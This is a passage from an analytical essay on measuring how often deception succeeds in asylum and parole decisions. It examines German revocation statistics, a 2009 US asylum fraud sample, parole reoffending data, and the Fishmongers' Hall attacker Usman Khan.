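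The rows count decisions made in a period. They don't follow one year's refugees from approval to review, so they can't show what share of the people approved in 2015, say, later lost protection. The government also doesn't record the grounds for each decision. A withdrawal is good evidence that officials thought they had made a mistake, but weaker evidence that the refugee had lied.

Die Linke suggests that even withdrawals are too common, because courts upheld only 36.3 per cent of the revocations and withdrawals that came before them in 2019. But that percentage appears to count every case closed without a ruling as a loss for the agency. In 2020, the agency won 395 of 961 court cases, the refugee won 77, and 489 ended on formal grounds. In 2025, according to the Bundesregierung, about 70 per cent of formal closures happened because someone had dropped the case or stopped pursuing it.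 The court statistics don't separate revocations from withdrawals, but they don't suggest that most withdrawals were mistakes.

### People recognised by questionnaire

The reviews of questionnaire cases are the best test of the optimistic view, because critics expected to find the most fraud there. In 2015 and 2016 the agency let many applicants from Syria, Iraq and Eritrea answer written questions instead of attending a hearing. The newspaper *Welt am Sonntag* later suggested to the agency's president that hundreds of thousands of people had obtained protection just by ticking a box for their country of origin.

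The Bundesministerium des Innern's *Ergänzende Informationen zur Asylstatistik für das dritte Quartal 2019* (2020) explains that officials could skip the asylum hearing only if they had no doubts about identity or origin and no security concerns. Leaving aside applications rejected on formal grounds, the asylum agency protected 100.0 per cent of Syrian applicants, 99.6 per cent of Eritreans and 99.1 per cent of Iraqis in 2015, though the Iraqi figure fell to 77.2 per cent the next year.

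The agency's later reviews of these people led to few withdrawals. In the first half of 2019, there were 70 withdrawals in more than 33,000 reviews, or 0.2 per cent, according to the questioners' preamble to the ministry's answer. In 2020, there were 310 in 81,076 decisions, or 0.4 per cent, according to the government's tables. The agency finished reviewing the questionnaire cases at the end of 2022.

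Interviews did not uncover more deception than reviews of the file alone. Of the 81,076 decisions in 2020, 52,305 followed an interview, and 104 of those (0.2 per cent) were withdrawals. Of the 28,771 made without an interview, 206 (0.7 per cent) were withdrawals. Interviews may still have been useful, because officials had less need to interview refugees whose files already contained grounds for withdrawal. That would leave mostly honest people to interview.

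According to Die Linke's preamble for 2020, the interior minister, Thomas de Maizière, claimed in 2015 that 30 per cent of all asylum seekers were falsely presenting themselves as Syrian. In 2019 the agency decided 76,936 reviews of Syrians after an interview, and only 149 people lost their protection. Some of them lost it because circumstances had changed, so probably fewer than 149 were exposed as impostors. If just 10 per cent of the people reviewed had been impostors, there would have been about 7,700 of them, and the interviewers would have missed at least 98 per cent.

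The Syrian row in the 2020 tables may leave out some impostors, because withdrawals were oddly common among some other nationalities. Of the reviews with an interview, 36 of 53 ended in withdrawal for people listed as Lebanese, 24 of 51 for Ethiopians and 12 of 23 for Armenians. The agency may have listed these people under their true nationality only after discovering that they had claimed another. But there were only 215 withdrawals after interviews that year across all nationalities. Adding all of them to the Syrian row, which covers 43,641 decisions, would bring its withdrawal rate to only about 0.5 per cent.

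The agency also checked 39,548 identity documents and faulted 267 of them, or 0.7 per cent, as forged or altered, according to a staff note on the government's answers (Die Linke, 2020). The government could not say how many of the 267 involved a deception about identity or origin. A real Syrian who couldn't get a passport from the state he was fleeing might have bought a forged one, while an impostor could carry a genuine document that belonged to someone else. The number of false Syrians could therefore be higher or lower than the number of forgeries.

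The interview statistics for 2019 are inconsistent. In January 2020 the Bundesministerium des Innern reported 1,115 revocations and withdrawals in 55,808 decisions after interviews during the first nine months of the year. In September 2020 the Bundesregierung reported 328 in 96,120 for the whole year. A year can't contain fewer cases than its first nine months, so either one table is wrong or the two use different definitions. The questionnaire cases show a similar but much smaller mismatch, with 177 losses of status in nine months and 164 in twelve. On the higher figures, 2 per cent of reviews after an interview ended in a loss of status, for all reasons combined, which is about six times the rate in the later figures but still far below 30 per cent.

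### The Bremen affair

In spring 2018 the agency's Bremen office faced allegations of wrongly granting protection in about 1,200 cases. The allegations seemed to show that the asylum system was easy to cheat, and the government announced a review of 18,000 positive decisions that the office had made since 2000.

The first reviews led to few withdrawals of protection. A preamble in *Fragen zur in der Presse skandalisierten Entscheidungspraxis*, from kleineAnfragen's archive of parliamentary questions, cites the government's figures for July 2018. Of 490 completed reviews, the agency had withdrawn protection in 13 cases, intended to withdraw it in 13 more, and had revoked it in four. Completed and intended withdrawals together make up 26 of the 490, or about 5 per cent, roughly nine times the national share for 2019 and 2020. But the 490 were fewer than 3 per cent of the decisions under review.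 If officials began with the most suspicious files, the share for the whole office would be lower.

Some of the disputed decisions concerned whether Germany could lawfully deport people to Bulgaria, so a refugee could benefit from them without lying. The Bremen office had prohibited such deportations, and headquarters later withdrew some of the prohibitions. By mid-May 2019, courts had restored the protection in all six of the Bremen cases they had reviewed, according to the people whose questions the ministry answered in January 2020.

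By 2022, Bünger, Gohlke and colleagues, in *Ergänzende Informationen zur Asylstatistik für das Jahr 2021*, had asked the interior minister whether she would rehabilitate the former head of the Bremen office and apologise because officials had publicly prejudged her. The affair shows that an early allegation of wrongful grants is not a reliable estimate of successful deception. It doesn't show that Bremen's applicants were all honest, because even a thorough review of 18,000 files would face the same limit as the national reviews.

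### What the reviewers could have missed

A low number of withdrawals could mean that few people lied, or that most liars told lies that nobody in Germany could disprove. If reviewers exposed half of the approved feigners, the 2019 and 2020 figures imply that feigners made up about 1.1 per cent of the people reviewed. If reviewers exposed one in ten, the share was 5.6 per cent. The share could have been 30 per cent only if reviewers missed 98 of every 100 feigners.

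Defenders of the German system can reply that such a high failure rate is hard to believe, at least for crude fraud. Coming from Syria was nearly enough to obtain protection, so most Syrians in the questionnaire procedure did not need an elaborate personal story, and the useful lie was about nationality. To maintain that lie years later, a Moroccan posing as a Syrian would need papers that passed a forgery test and would have to get through a new interview with someone who could ask about his home town, school and relatives. Some impostors would manage this, but it is hard to see how nearly all of them could.

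The agency also had reason to look hard. It increased the number of employees working only on reviews from 268 in mid-2018 to 797 at the end of 2019, and its president, Hans-Eckhard Sommer, called it a "revocation authority". American officials sent only 111 requests for checks abroad in five years, so they could plausibly have missed a great deal of fraud because they barely looked for it. That is less plausible for an agency that called in tens of thousands of refugees for questioning.

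The reply is much weaker for claims that depend on private events. Zhenyi Li's false story of a forced abortion, which won her asylum in the United States, could also have passed a German review. She was Chinese, and neither a passport check nor questions about her home town would have shown whether the abortion took place. An interviewer might have caught her contradicting her earlier testimony, but people recognised by questionnaire had given no earlier oral testimony. So although the questionnaire cases are good evidence about false nationality, they are poor evidence about invented persecution.

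The time available for each case also limits what one can conclude. Even if all 797 employees had stayed on reviews throughout 2020, each would have had to close more than 300 cases, or more than one every working day. Other staff may have helped. Reviews took nearly a year on average, but most of that time must have been spent waiting. The government had no statistics on how long the interviews lasted.

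Some people never came to an interview. The agency sent about 155,000 summonses in 2019 and 2020 and interviewed about 137,000 people. Some of the difference of 18,000 may be due to people who received two summonses, moved away or had an appointment cancelled during the pandemic. But a person with something to hide had more reason than others not to come. The ministry said that most people complied, though it kept no statistics on refusals.

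Better information produced more withdrawals. In 2020 the agency decided 5,216 reviews that had begun with a specific reason or a security warning from another authority, and 276 of them ended in withdrawal. That is 5.3 per cent, compared with less than 0.5 per cent of the other reviews. Interviews followed the same pattern once they became rare and selective:

| Period | Review decisions after an interview | Withdrawals for deception | Share |
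|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 57,560 | 215 | 0.4% |
| January to August 2023 | 493 | 26 | 5% |
| January to November 2025 | 344 | 32 | 9% |

The rise supports the optimists if the agency was picking out the right people, because that would mean officials can recognise suspicious cases and the rest are mostly genuine. It supports the critics if the rise came from reviewers knowing more about the selected refugees, because the routine reviewers of 2020 might then have withdrawn far more grants with the same information. The statistics fit both explanations, and each is probably partly right. A very low average can also include groups in which exposed deception is common. Among Armenians, 65 of 192 reviews in the first eleven months of 2025 ended in withdrawal.

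### From few feigners to a low success rate

According to Hohlfeld (2018), in *Vermerk zur Antwort der Bundesregierung auf die Kleine Anfrage der LINKEN*, a Die Linke staff paper, the German government itself regarded a low revocation rate as a sign of quality. The withdrawal rate would be a better measure for this purpose, since revocations mostly reflect changes abroad. But even a perfect count of withdrawals would give the share of feigners among the approved. To get from there to the success rate, one also needs the share of applicants approved and the base rate:

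success rate = share of feigners among the approved × share of applicants approved ÷ base rate

Suppose an office approves half of its applicants and 1 per cent of those approved are feigners. Approved feigners then make up 0.5 per cent of all applicants. The success rate of feigning is 2.5 per cent if 20 per cent of applicants feign, but 50 per cent if only 1 per cent do.

Many critics of the asylum system believe that a large share of applicants lie. If they are right, and the German reviews were even moderately good at finding liars, then officials must have stopped most of the liars at the first attempt. If few applicants lie, the success rate might be high, but there would be little fraud to worry about. Critics who believe that lying is both common and usually successful therefore have to argue that the reviews missed almost all the liars. That argument is easier to make about invented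 persecution than about invented nationality.

For the questionnaire cases, however, the success rate may have been high. In 2015 the agency protected practically every Syrian whose claim it decided on the merits, so an impostor whom officials accepted as Syrian was almost certain to obtain protection. The only real obstacle was the initial check of identity and origin. The number of withdrawals may have been low because that check stopped most false Syrians, in which case feigning seldom succeeded, or because few people tried, in which case even a weak check would have produced the same number. The reviews covered only people who had passed the check, so they contain no count of those it stopped.

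Parole offers less direct support, because nobody asks released prisoners again a few years later whether they were sorry. People who trust parole boards cite the California board's low grant rate and low reoffending among released life prisoners. The reoffending rate depends heavily on how long researchers follow the prisoners and on whether they count arrests, convictions, returns for breaking parole conditions or only the gravest crimes. Even a rate close to zero would be better evidence that the board had judged danger well than that the prisoners had been sincere.

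## The case that existing records cannot give a rate

People who think pretence often succeeds cite deceptions that came to light, while people who think it seldom succeeds cite how few came to light in Germany. Neither group can calculate a success rate without another figure, such as the share of liars whom reviewers failed to catch. A third group holds that no institution has recorded such figures, and that both camps therefore claim more than their data support.

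In 2009 the fraud unit of US Citizenship and Immigration Services drafted a study that seemed able to give a rate, because it assessed a random sample of asylum applications, including some that officers had not approved. The sample avoided the main weakness of the New York prosecutions, which had begun with suspected lawyers, and of the German reviews, which covered only people who already had protection. But politicians misread the study's best-known result, a figure of 70 per cent, and the service never published the draft.

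### A random sample of asylum claims

*Asylum Fraud* (Crocetti, 2014) describes how the assessment worked. It is written testimony to a congressional subcommittee by Crocetti, who had designed and led the fraud unit. The unit drew 239 applications at random from 8,555 that were pending or completed between May and October 2005. Its officers read each applicant's file and searched government and commercial databases. When they found something suspicious that might be checkable abroad, they asked for an overseas verification. A team of senior officers, lawyers and managers at headquarters then reviewed the results.

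*Asylum Fraud* (2014), the record of the House Judiciary Committee's hearing, gives the definitions. The reviewers counted a case as fraud only if reliable evidence proved a material misrepresentation about the applicant's eligibility, and the applicant's contradictory testimony was not enough. If they saw signs of fraud but had nothing outside the testimony to confirm it, they recorded "indicators of possible fraud".

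| Finding | Applications | Share | What had happened to the claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proven fraud | 29 | 12% | Asylum officers had already granted 12 |
| Indicators of possible fraud | 138 | 58% | 105 went to immigration court, and the fraud unit never learned the results |
| No indicators | 72 | 30% | – |

The sample was large enough to support the finding of 12 per cent. The unit had consulted government statisticians and planned for a fraud rate of no more than 20 per cent, with a margin of error of 5 percentage points at 95 per cent confidence. The usual formula gives 1.96² × 0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 0.05², or about 246 cases, which falls to 239 after adjusting for the limited number of applications. The margin for a finding of 12 per cent is about 4 points, so if the same officers had checked all 8,555 applications in the same way, they would probably have proved fraud in 8 to 16 per cent.

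How much fraud they could prove depended on how much checking they could do. Of the 59 cases the unit sent abroad, it got results for only 26, because the government had too few people overseas and the State Department had other priorities. Those checks found fraud in 17 cases, presumably more than half of the 29 proven cases. Headquarters reclassified six others as free of fraud, and nobody completed the remaining 27 checks. If those 27 had found fraud at the same rate, proven cases would have risen to about 47, or 20 per cent of the sample, even though the applicants' lies would have been the same.

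### From possible fraud to 70 per cent

A week before the hearing, The Washington Times (2014) reported that "at least 70 percent" of asylum applications showed signs of fraud and that many had been approved anyway. Bob Goodlatte, the committee's chairman, correctly told the hearing that 70 per cent was the combined rate of "proven or possible fraud". Later in the same speech, he said that if 70 per cent of the 29,484 grants of asylum in 2012 rested on fraudulent applications, taxpayers were losing hundreds of millions of dollars a year, if not billions.

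Goodlatte's hypothetical treated possible fraud as actual fraud. It also took a percentage of applications from 2005 and applied it to people approved in 2012. Based on the draft's numbers, most of the suspicious applicants had apparently not yet been approved. Asylum officers had presumably declined to approve the 105 people whose cases went to court, so they can have approved at most 33 of the 138 possible frauds. Adding the 12 proven frauds gives at most 45 of the 167 suspicious applications, or 27 per cent. Immigration judges may have approved others later.

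Others read the draft much as Goodlatte did. Representative Steve King told the hearing that he would interpret the figure as "likely fraud". Vaughan (2014), in *House Hearing on Asylum Reveals Rampant Fraud, More Abuse of Executive Discretion*, a post for a think tank that favours lower immigration, called the possible indicators "strong indicators" and the other 30 per cent "confirmed to be fraud-free". According to Newsmax, a group of Republicans then asked GAO how much public money went to people who "succeed in their fraudulent schemes".

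The indicators Vaughan reports vary widely in strength. Some applicants had made materially inconsistent or untrue statements, some had told stories that resembled known frauds, and some had used a lawyer or adviser whom the authorities had investigated. A proven lie about a beating would be serious evidence, but a lawyer under suspicion can have honest clients, and thousands of people may tell similar stories because the same government persecuted them in the same way. Representative Zoe Lofgren pointed out that a poor memory or a translation error can also damage an applicant's credibility. She added that, according to the draft itself, an adverse credibility finding does not necessarily demonstrate fraud.

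Gowdy, the subcommittee's chairman, referred to studies that had found fraud levels "as high as 70 percent", which makes the number sound like an upper limit. But The Washington Times reported that the investigators thought even 70 per cent might be too low, because they could have missed problems in the other applications. A well-prepared false claim would leave no indicators. Seventy per cent is therefore too high as a minimum for fraud and is not a safe maximum either. The sample supports a minimum of roughly 12 per cent, give or take the sampling error, and no maximum.

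### Why the draft stayed unpublished

Crocetti and the agency gave different reasons for its decision to withhold the draft. Crocetti said the whole series of fraud assessments had become political once outsiders heard about the high rates in some of them. Several departments had to approve each report, and the service completed only four of the eight it had worked on between 2005 and 2008. According to GAO, the fraud unit did not release the asylum draft because of doubts about the validity and soundness of its methods.

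Both explanations may be true. Crocetti acknowledged that his staff were immigration officers without expertise in social science, and in January 2010 he handed the programme over to the service's policy office. The service then hired the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton to review the draft, and in September 2012 the consultants advised against releasing it. They found that the assessment was poorly planned, had methodological problems and was unclear in places. Goodlatte accused the government of hiring contractors "to rebut the findings of fraud", but the consultants also recommended ways to improve future studies.

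Crocetti still thought the service should have approved the draft, if only to guide its own anti-fraud work. He noted that GAO had found the assessment method a reasonable basis for projecting how often fraud occurred. But GAO reached that view in March 2006, more than three years before the asylum draft, so it can't show whether the reviewers classified asylum claims properly. His argument about internal use is stronger. Even without knowing the overall rate, an agency can learn from a sample which checks expose lies and which countries need more staff.

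The same programme had more success with visas for religious workers. The US immigration service (USCIS, 2006) found fraud in 33 per cent of a random sample of these petitions. Its officers could visit the organisation that had offered the job, which was particularly effective for identifying organisations that did not exist. Three petitioners withdrew after officers interviewed them.

An asylum officer has no employer to visit and often no document to check. Immigration officials told GAO that asylum is harder to study than other benefits because claims generally rest on testimony, which makes fraud harder to prove, and because confidentiality rules restrict inquiries. Even with a fair random sample of applicants, the fraud unit would have no way to find out whether the police in another country had beaten them.

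As of September 2015, the service planned new studies of fraud rates in other benefits but not in asylum. GAO reports that the immigration courts completed an asylum fraud risk assessment in August 2019 and that the service finished a fraud risk profile in February 2021. Both identified ways of cheating and judged how likely and how damaging each one was. They help managers decide where to put investigators, but GAO mentions no measured fraud rate from either. The service's officials had told GAO that estimating a rate and assessing risks were separate tasks.

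Even people who think asylum fraud is widespread sometimes accept that nobody can measure it. In *Fraud in the "Credible Fear" Process*, published by the same think tank as Vaughan's post, Arthur (2017) says it is "impossible to measure the extent of fraud", but calls the 2009 draft "perhaps the most substantive attempt" to examine the problem. That seems fair, and it shows how little evidence there is.

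### What the counts do establish

Existing records can still rule out some success rates. Let E be the number of approved applicants later exposed as feigners, assuming that every exposure is correct, and let R be the number of applicants refused. The success rate is lowest if the exposed people were the only feigners to get through and every refused applicant was also feigning. It is highest if none of the refused applicants was feigning. The success rate therefore lies between:

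E ÷ (E + R) and 1

The imaginary institution from the start, which exposed 40 people and refused 600, had a success rate somewhere between 40 ÷ 640, or about 6 per cent, and 100 per cent. Exposing 100 people instead of 40 would raise the minimum only to about 14 per cent.

Confirmed lies among the refused applicants would lower the maximum success rate. Suppose 60 of the 600 had confessed or submitted provably false papers. Even if all 400 approved applicants were feigning, the rate could not exceed 400 ÷ 460, or 87 per cent. To narrow the range, an institution would have to investigate applicants it had already refused, which it has little practical reason to do.

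The range is narrow only when an office refuses almost nobody, because then nearly all feigners must have succeeded, however few there were. For parole the range is useless. Boards keep no count of released prisoners whose remorse proved false, so the minimum is zero and the maximum is still 100 per cent.

Getting from a range to a single figure takes two more numbers. Let d be the exposure rate among approved feigners, and let q be the share of refused applicants who were feigning. There are then E ÷ d approved feigners and q × R refused ones, and the success rate, s, is:

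s = (E ÷ d) ÷ (E ÷ d + qR)

The next table applies this formula to the same institution.

| Exposure rate (d) | 5% of refused were feigning | 20% of refused were feigning | 60% of refused were feigning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 57% | 25% | 10% |
| 50% | 73% | 40% | 18% |
| 25% | 84% | 57% | 31% |

Every cell in the table is consistent with the institution's records. The estimated success rate is 10 per cent assuming that investigators catch every liar and most refused applicants were lying, but 84 per cent assuming that investigators catch a quarter of the liars and officials mostly refuse honest people.

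The institution does not observe d or q. It could calculate d only if it could count the approved feigners whom nobody has exposed, and q only if it knew which refusals were correct. On the correctness of refusals, its files contain only the opinions of the officials who refused, and an appeal adds another opinion, often about the same testimony.

Exposure can also depend on events unrelated to official checks. At the House Judiciary Committee hearing, Jan Ting, a law professor and former immigration official, described a hotel housekeeper in New York who admitted inventing a rape in Guinea to obtain asylum. Her admission became public because she had accused the head of the International Monetary Fund of raping her. Ting also described a man who had claimed that his parents were murdered, but they came to his funeral after the police shot him. Such cases show that some feigners escape every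 official check, but they cannot be used to estimate how many.

### Trying to fill in the missing numbers

The share of feigners inferred from a record depends heavily on the share of deceptions assumed to be exposed. In 2020, German reviewers withdrew protection for deception in 0.55 per cent of the cases they decided. If they exposed only one deception in twenty, the true share of feigners among the people reviewed was about 11 per cent (0.55 × 20). If they exposed one in two, it was 1.1 per cent. Neither figure can serve as an estimate, because nobody has shown which exposure rate is closer to the truth.

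Eleven per cent would not be the success rate either, because the reviews didn't cover the liars whom the agency had refused.

The 2009 American sample comes closer, because the fraud unit applied the same kinds of checks to applicants whom officers had approved and to those they had not. Of the 29 proven frauds, officers had granted 12, or 41 per cent. If the checks exposed the same share of liars in both groups, the unknown exposure rate cancels out:

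(12 ÷ d) ÷ (12 ÷ d + 17 ÷ d) = 12 ÷ 29 = 41%

The 41 per cent figure is probably the closest these records come to a measured success rate, and it does not support either camp very well. It may be too low, because officers probably refuse the lies that are easiest to disprove, so the fraud unit would have exposed a larger share of the refused liars. If it exposed half of them but only a quarter of the approved liars, the success rate would be 59 per cent. With only 29 cases, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 25 to 60 per cent. Some of the other 17 applicants may also have been waiting for a decision or have won in court later.

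The 138 possible frauds make the rate much more uncertain. Suppose officers approved all 33 who did not go to court. If these 33 were the only liars among the 138, 45 of 62 feigners succeeded, or 73 per cent. If the liars were instead the 105 who went to court, only 12 of 134 had succeeded by that stage, or 9 per cent. Both calculations assume that the 72 applicants without indicators were all honest.

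Some figures in such a range can still be more believable than others. Interviewers and people who have coached applicants may have good grounds for estimating how often particular lies come to light, and their experience is evidence about d. But a success rate worked out from that evidence depends on their judgement as well as on the official count, so anyone who publishes it should state the exposure rate they assumed.

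### Judging risk instead of sincerity

If nobody can tell how often false remorse succeeds, a parole board could stop judging remorse and concentrate on danger, which is already the main concern of most parole standards. A board can check its forecasts of danger, though imperfectly, against what released prisoners do, but it has no way to check its opinion of a prisoner's remorse. On this argument, remorse deserves weight only to the extent that it improves the forecast, because any further weight rewards prisoners for a performance.

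The change would help some honest people. An innocent prisoner would no longer have to choose between professing remorse for a crime he didn't commit and damaging his chance of release. A sincere prisoner who speaks badly would be at less of a disadvantage compared with a fluent one who is pretending. The success rate of feigned remorse would also matter much less, because feigning would gain the prisoner little.

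Boards still could not ignore sincerity entirely. Where a statute mentions remorse, as Connecticut's does, the legislature would have to change the law. Risk assessments can also depend on apparent sincerity. The Psychopathy Checklist rates lack of remorse, so a prisoner who deceives the psychologist may get a lower score, and the board would then rely on the deception without having heard it. Prisoners can also feign plans for the future, such as an intention to stay sober or keep away from old friends.

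Security vetters try to forecast how people will behave, but serious betrayal is so rare that they have too few cases to work out which traits predict it.

The argument works least well for asylum, because an asylum claim depends on whether the applicant's account is true. In a sense the officer is also making a forecast, since the applicant's fear must be well founded. Ting told the subcommittee that the US Supreme Court had indicated in 1987 that even a 10 per cent chance of persecution could be enough. But the officer usually can't estimate that chance without deciding whether to believe the applicant. A woman who says the police tortured her for organising a strike may be in great danger if she is telling the truth and in very little if she isn't. As GAO notes, US law allows credible testimony to establish a claim without corroboration, so the officer may have nothing else to assess.

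Officials can sometimes judge an asylum claim by conditions in the home country instead of the applicant's personal story, as Germany did for Syrians in 2015, but they still had to decide who was Syrian. Forecasts of persecution are also hard to check afterwards. A parole board can follow the prisoners it releases, but a refugee granted asylum stays away from the country where the persecution might have happened. Only what happens to applicants who are refused and sent home could test the officer's forecast.

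## What later conduct shows about people released and people refused

A parole board can follow the prisoners it releases. Occasionally a court order or the end of a sentence frees people whom officials wanted to keep in custody, and researchers can follow them too. These follow-ups are the closest thing to an independent check on the original decisions. But they record arrests, violence and returns to custody, so anyone who uses them to count feigners has to assume how sincerity affects later behaviour.

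### Reoffending and remorse

A man who sincerely regrets a robbery may still go back to crime because he is addicted, has no job or still sees the friends he used to rob with. A man who felt no remorse may stay out of prison because he is 60, sees a probation officer every week or no longer meets the kind of person he used to harm. He may also commit crimes that nobody reports or solves.

Figures from New York show how much depends on the assumption. Laqueur and Copus (2022), in *An Algorithmic Assessment of Parole Decisions*, studied men who came before the state's parole board. Of those the board released between 2012 and 2015, police arrested an average of 31 per cent within three years. Let f be the share of feigners among the released men, a the arrest rate of the sincere men and b the arrest rate of the feigners. Then:

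31% = (1 − f) × a + f × b

Each row of the next table satisfies this equation.

| Arrest rate of sincere men (a) | Arrest rate of feigners (b) | Share of feigners among the released (f) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 55% | 20% |
| 10% | 40% | 70% |
| 31% | 31% | Anything from 0 to 100% |

Nobody can measure a or b without first knowing which men were sincere, which is what the arrests were supposed to show.

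Even if the top row were correct, arrests would be a poor way to identify individual feigners. Of every 100 men released, police would arrest 20 who were sincere and 11 who had feigned remorse, while another nine feigners would avoid arrest. Anyone who treated each arrest as proof of false remorse would count 31 feigners instead of 20, and nearly two-thirds of those 31 would have been sincere.

The type of crime also affects the arrest rate. Laqueur and Copus found that police arrested only about 1 per cent of the men convicted of second-degree murder for a violent offence after release, compared with almost 12 per cent of those convicted of third-degree burglary. Differences in sincerity are unlikely to explain so large a gap. The murderers had probably served longer sentences and were older when released. The same factors may explain the low reoffending rate of released life prisoners,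 which defenders of parole boards cite. If only one released murderer in a hundred is arrested for violence, a board could believe every murderer who feigned remorse and still see almost none of them arrested for a violent offence.

Official records also miss some crimes. The New York data covered only arrests within the state, so a man arrested in New Jersey would count as a success. An arrest doesn't prove guilt either. Some researchers studying violence by psychiatric patients have asked the patients and people who know them about it. In *From Dangerousness to Risk Assessment of Community Violence*, Steadman (2000) describes this method and reports that clinicians' predictions about male patients did better relative to chance in studies that added the patients' own reports to official records. Those studies had improved in other ways too, but the result suggests that an official's apparent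 accuracy depends partly on how hard researchers look for later violence.

### Good behaviour in treatment

Like parole commissioners, therapists who treat prisoners have to judge whether a man has changed. They see him for longer than commissioners do, and they often record their judgement as a rating, which researchers can compare with his later crimes. This comparison is a useful test of whether professionals can recognise the kind of change that prevents reoffending, although the ratings don't measure remorse.

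Seto and Barbaree (1999), in *Psychopathy, treatment behavior, and sex offender recidivism*, studied 283 sex offenders. They assessed treatment behaviour by the men's conduct in sessions, the quality of their homework, and overall ratings of their motivation and change. They predicted that men who behaved well in treatment would do better on parole and reoffend less.

Instead they found that men who scored higher on psychopathy and had also behaved better in treatment were almost four times as likely as the other offenders to commit a serious new offence. This seemed to fit what Porter and colleagues later argued about psychopathic men and parole boards. A psychopathic man who feels no remorse but hands in excellent homework may have worked out what therapists want to see, in which case his good rating would be a warning sign.

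*Psychopathy, treatment behavior, and recidivism* (2005) followed the same men for longer, using more complete data from a national police database, and did not confirm the finding. Psychopathy still predicted general and serious reoffending, but treatment behaviour was no longer related to either. In a sample of 283, the group with both high psychopathy scores and good treatment behaviour can't have been very large, and only some of those men committed serious new offences. A few crimes missing from the earlier records could therefore have changed the result considerably.

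Langton, Barbaree and colleagues (2006), in *Sex offenders' response to treatment and its association with recidivism*, found nearly the reverse of the 1999 result. Among men who scored 25 or more on the Psychopathy Checklist, a lower threshold than the usual 30, those who had responded worse to treatment committed new sexual offences sooner. The effect was no longer statistically significant once the researchers removed the men who had not completed treatment. Men who drop out are unlikely to be feigning progress, so the result is weak evidence about men who finish the programme and appear to have changed.

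The later studies remove the best evidence that good behaviour by psychopathic men is a sign of danger, but they don't show that therapists can recognise real change. The men with good ratings in the 2005 follow-up did no better than the others, though they should have if therapists could recognise real change and if real change reduced reoffending.

Even so, ratings that fail to predict reoffending don't show how many men were feigning. Suppose that 40 per cent of the men with good ratings reoffend, and so do 40 per cent of those with bad ratings. The ratings may be worthless. It may also be that half of the men with good ratings really changed and reoffend at a rate of 20 per cent, while the other half pretended and reoffend at 60 per cent, which still averages 40 per cent.

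### Usman Khan and the date of an intention

On 29 November 2019 Usman Khan, a convicted terrorist under supervision in the community, stabbed Saskia Jones and Jack Merritt to death at an event in Fishmongers' Hall, London. Learning Together, a Cambridge University programme in which students study alongside prisoners, had organised the event and invited him as a former participant.

BBC's *Fishmongers' Hall* explains that a Court of Appeal ruling meant the prison had to release Khan, a terrorist, automatically, and that the Parole Board had no say in whether he was safe. Officials therefore did not decide to free him in the belief that he had reformed.

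The officials who assessed him had not believed he was safe either. The Chief Coroner's *Inquests Arising from the Deaths in the Fishmongers' Hall Terror Attack* (2021) reports that in April 2018 a prison psychologist found a high risk that he would become involved in extremist activity after release. His probation officer judged that he posed a very high risk of serious harm to the public. Shortly before he left prison in December 2018, the authorities received intelligence that he intended to return to his old ways and carry out an attack. He was still a high-risk Category A prisoner when he was released, which is very rare.

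Khan did obtain favourable decisions later. During 2019 he appeared to comply with the conditions of his release and avoided his old associates. Officials gradually relaxed his curfew, and in September he moved from a probation hostel to a private flat. His offender manager allowed him to attend the London event. The officials supervising him were still cautious enough to refuse to let him apply for a job driving a dumper truck. But the inquest jury found that they had a "blind spot" to his particular risks because of his "poster boy" image.

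Whether Khan was pretending throughout 2019 depends on when he decided to attack, which can't be determined from the attack itself. According to the Chief Coroner's report, he began buying items for the attack on 20 November and bought most of them, probably including the knives, on 28 November. He therefore had a plan by the day before the attack at the latest, and perhaps nine days before, but the purchases don't show when he first formed the intention.

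He may have left prison intending to kill and spent 11 months appearing to comply. The psychologist's assessment and the intelligence from before his release support this. He may instead have had no definite plan for most of that time and formed one as his life got worse. He applied for jobs without success, his mentoring stopped abruptly, and he became more isolated. On 14 November he was upset when two police officers came to photograph his DVDs and video games. MI5 and the police investigated him throughout his time in the community and detected no significant suspicious activity, which is consistent with either a late decision or successful concealment.

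An intermediate possibility is that Khan kept his extremist beliefs all along but planned nothing until the invitation in August gave him a date and a place. In that case he would have feigned a change of beliefs from the start, but his statements that he had no plan to attack anyone would have been true for several months.

Evidence from the time of the apparent reform is more useful than the later crime. In notes for the inquest jury, the judge referred to substantial intelligence that Khan was radicalising others and involved in violence in prison, including when he was apparently engaging positively with staff. If the intelligence was correct, he behaved differently in front of staff than he did elsewhere, which would be good evidence of pretence even without the later attack.

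A database that classified released prisoners by their later crimes would have counted Khan as a success on 28 November and a failure the next day. If Learning Together had cancelled the event, he might have been counted as a success for longer without being any more sincere. The judge asked the jurors to ignore hindsight when they considered whether the decision to let him attend had been reasonable at the time. The jury still found failures in how the authorities managed him and shared information about him.

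Those failures make it harder to say how much Khan's pretence contributed. The BBC's *Could Fishmongers' Hall attacker Usman Khan have been stopped?* notes that counter-terrorism experts fully understood the threat, but some of the people who dealt with him directly did not know all of the experts' fears. A supervisor who hasn't seen the worst intelligence is easier to convince, so someone equally good at pretending might fail with better-informed officials.

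### The missing outcomes of people refused

None of this evidence covers the people whom officials refused, so the selective labels problem remains. A statistical model built on data about released people can predict how the refused people would have behaved, but the prediction may be wrong. Suppose a prisoner with a short criminal record threatens someone during his hearing, and the board refuses him. A model that uses only his record will compare him with released men who had short records and made no threats, and will underestimate his risk. If a board instead refuses men because their original crimes were notorious, and these men are now old and harmless, the model may overestimate their risk.

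One remedy is to compare lenient officials with strict ones. This works if cases are assigned at random, so that each official sees similar applicants. The next table gives an invented example.

| | Strict official | Lenient official |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Released | 20 | 40 |
| Reoffended after release | 4 | 12 |

Assume that the lenient official releases everyone the strict one would have released, plus 20 others. The 20 whom both would release should produce about four reoffenders, as the strict official's 20 did, so the other 20 account for the remaining eight. Their reoffending rate is therefore 40 per cent, twice that of the people the strict official released. The lenient official's decisions reveal the outcomes for some of the people a strict official would have refused.

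Both officials would have refused the remaining 60 applicants, so comparing the officials can't show how many of those 60 would have reoffended. If all 100 had been released, anywhere from 12 to 72 could have reoffended. Laqueur and Copus warn that this limitation is particularly serious for parole, because even the most lenient commissioner may refuse most applicants.

The assumption about who gets released is also doubtful when applicants feign sincerity. One commissioner may trust fluent applicants, while another distrusts them and prefers those who struggle to explain themselves. The lenient commissioner might then release 40 people but refuse some whom the strict one would have released. Subtracting four from 12 would then not isolate the people whom only the lenient commissioner would release, and the figure of 40 per cent would be wrong.

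### Men the New York board refused

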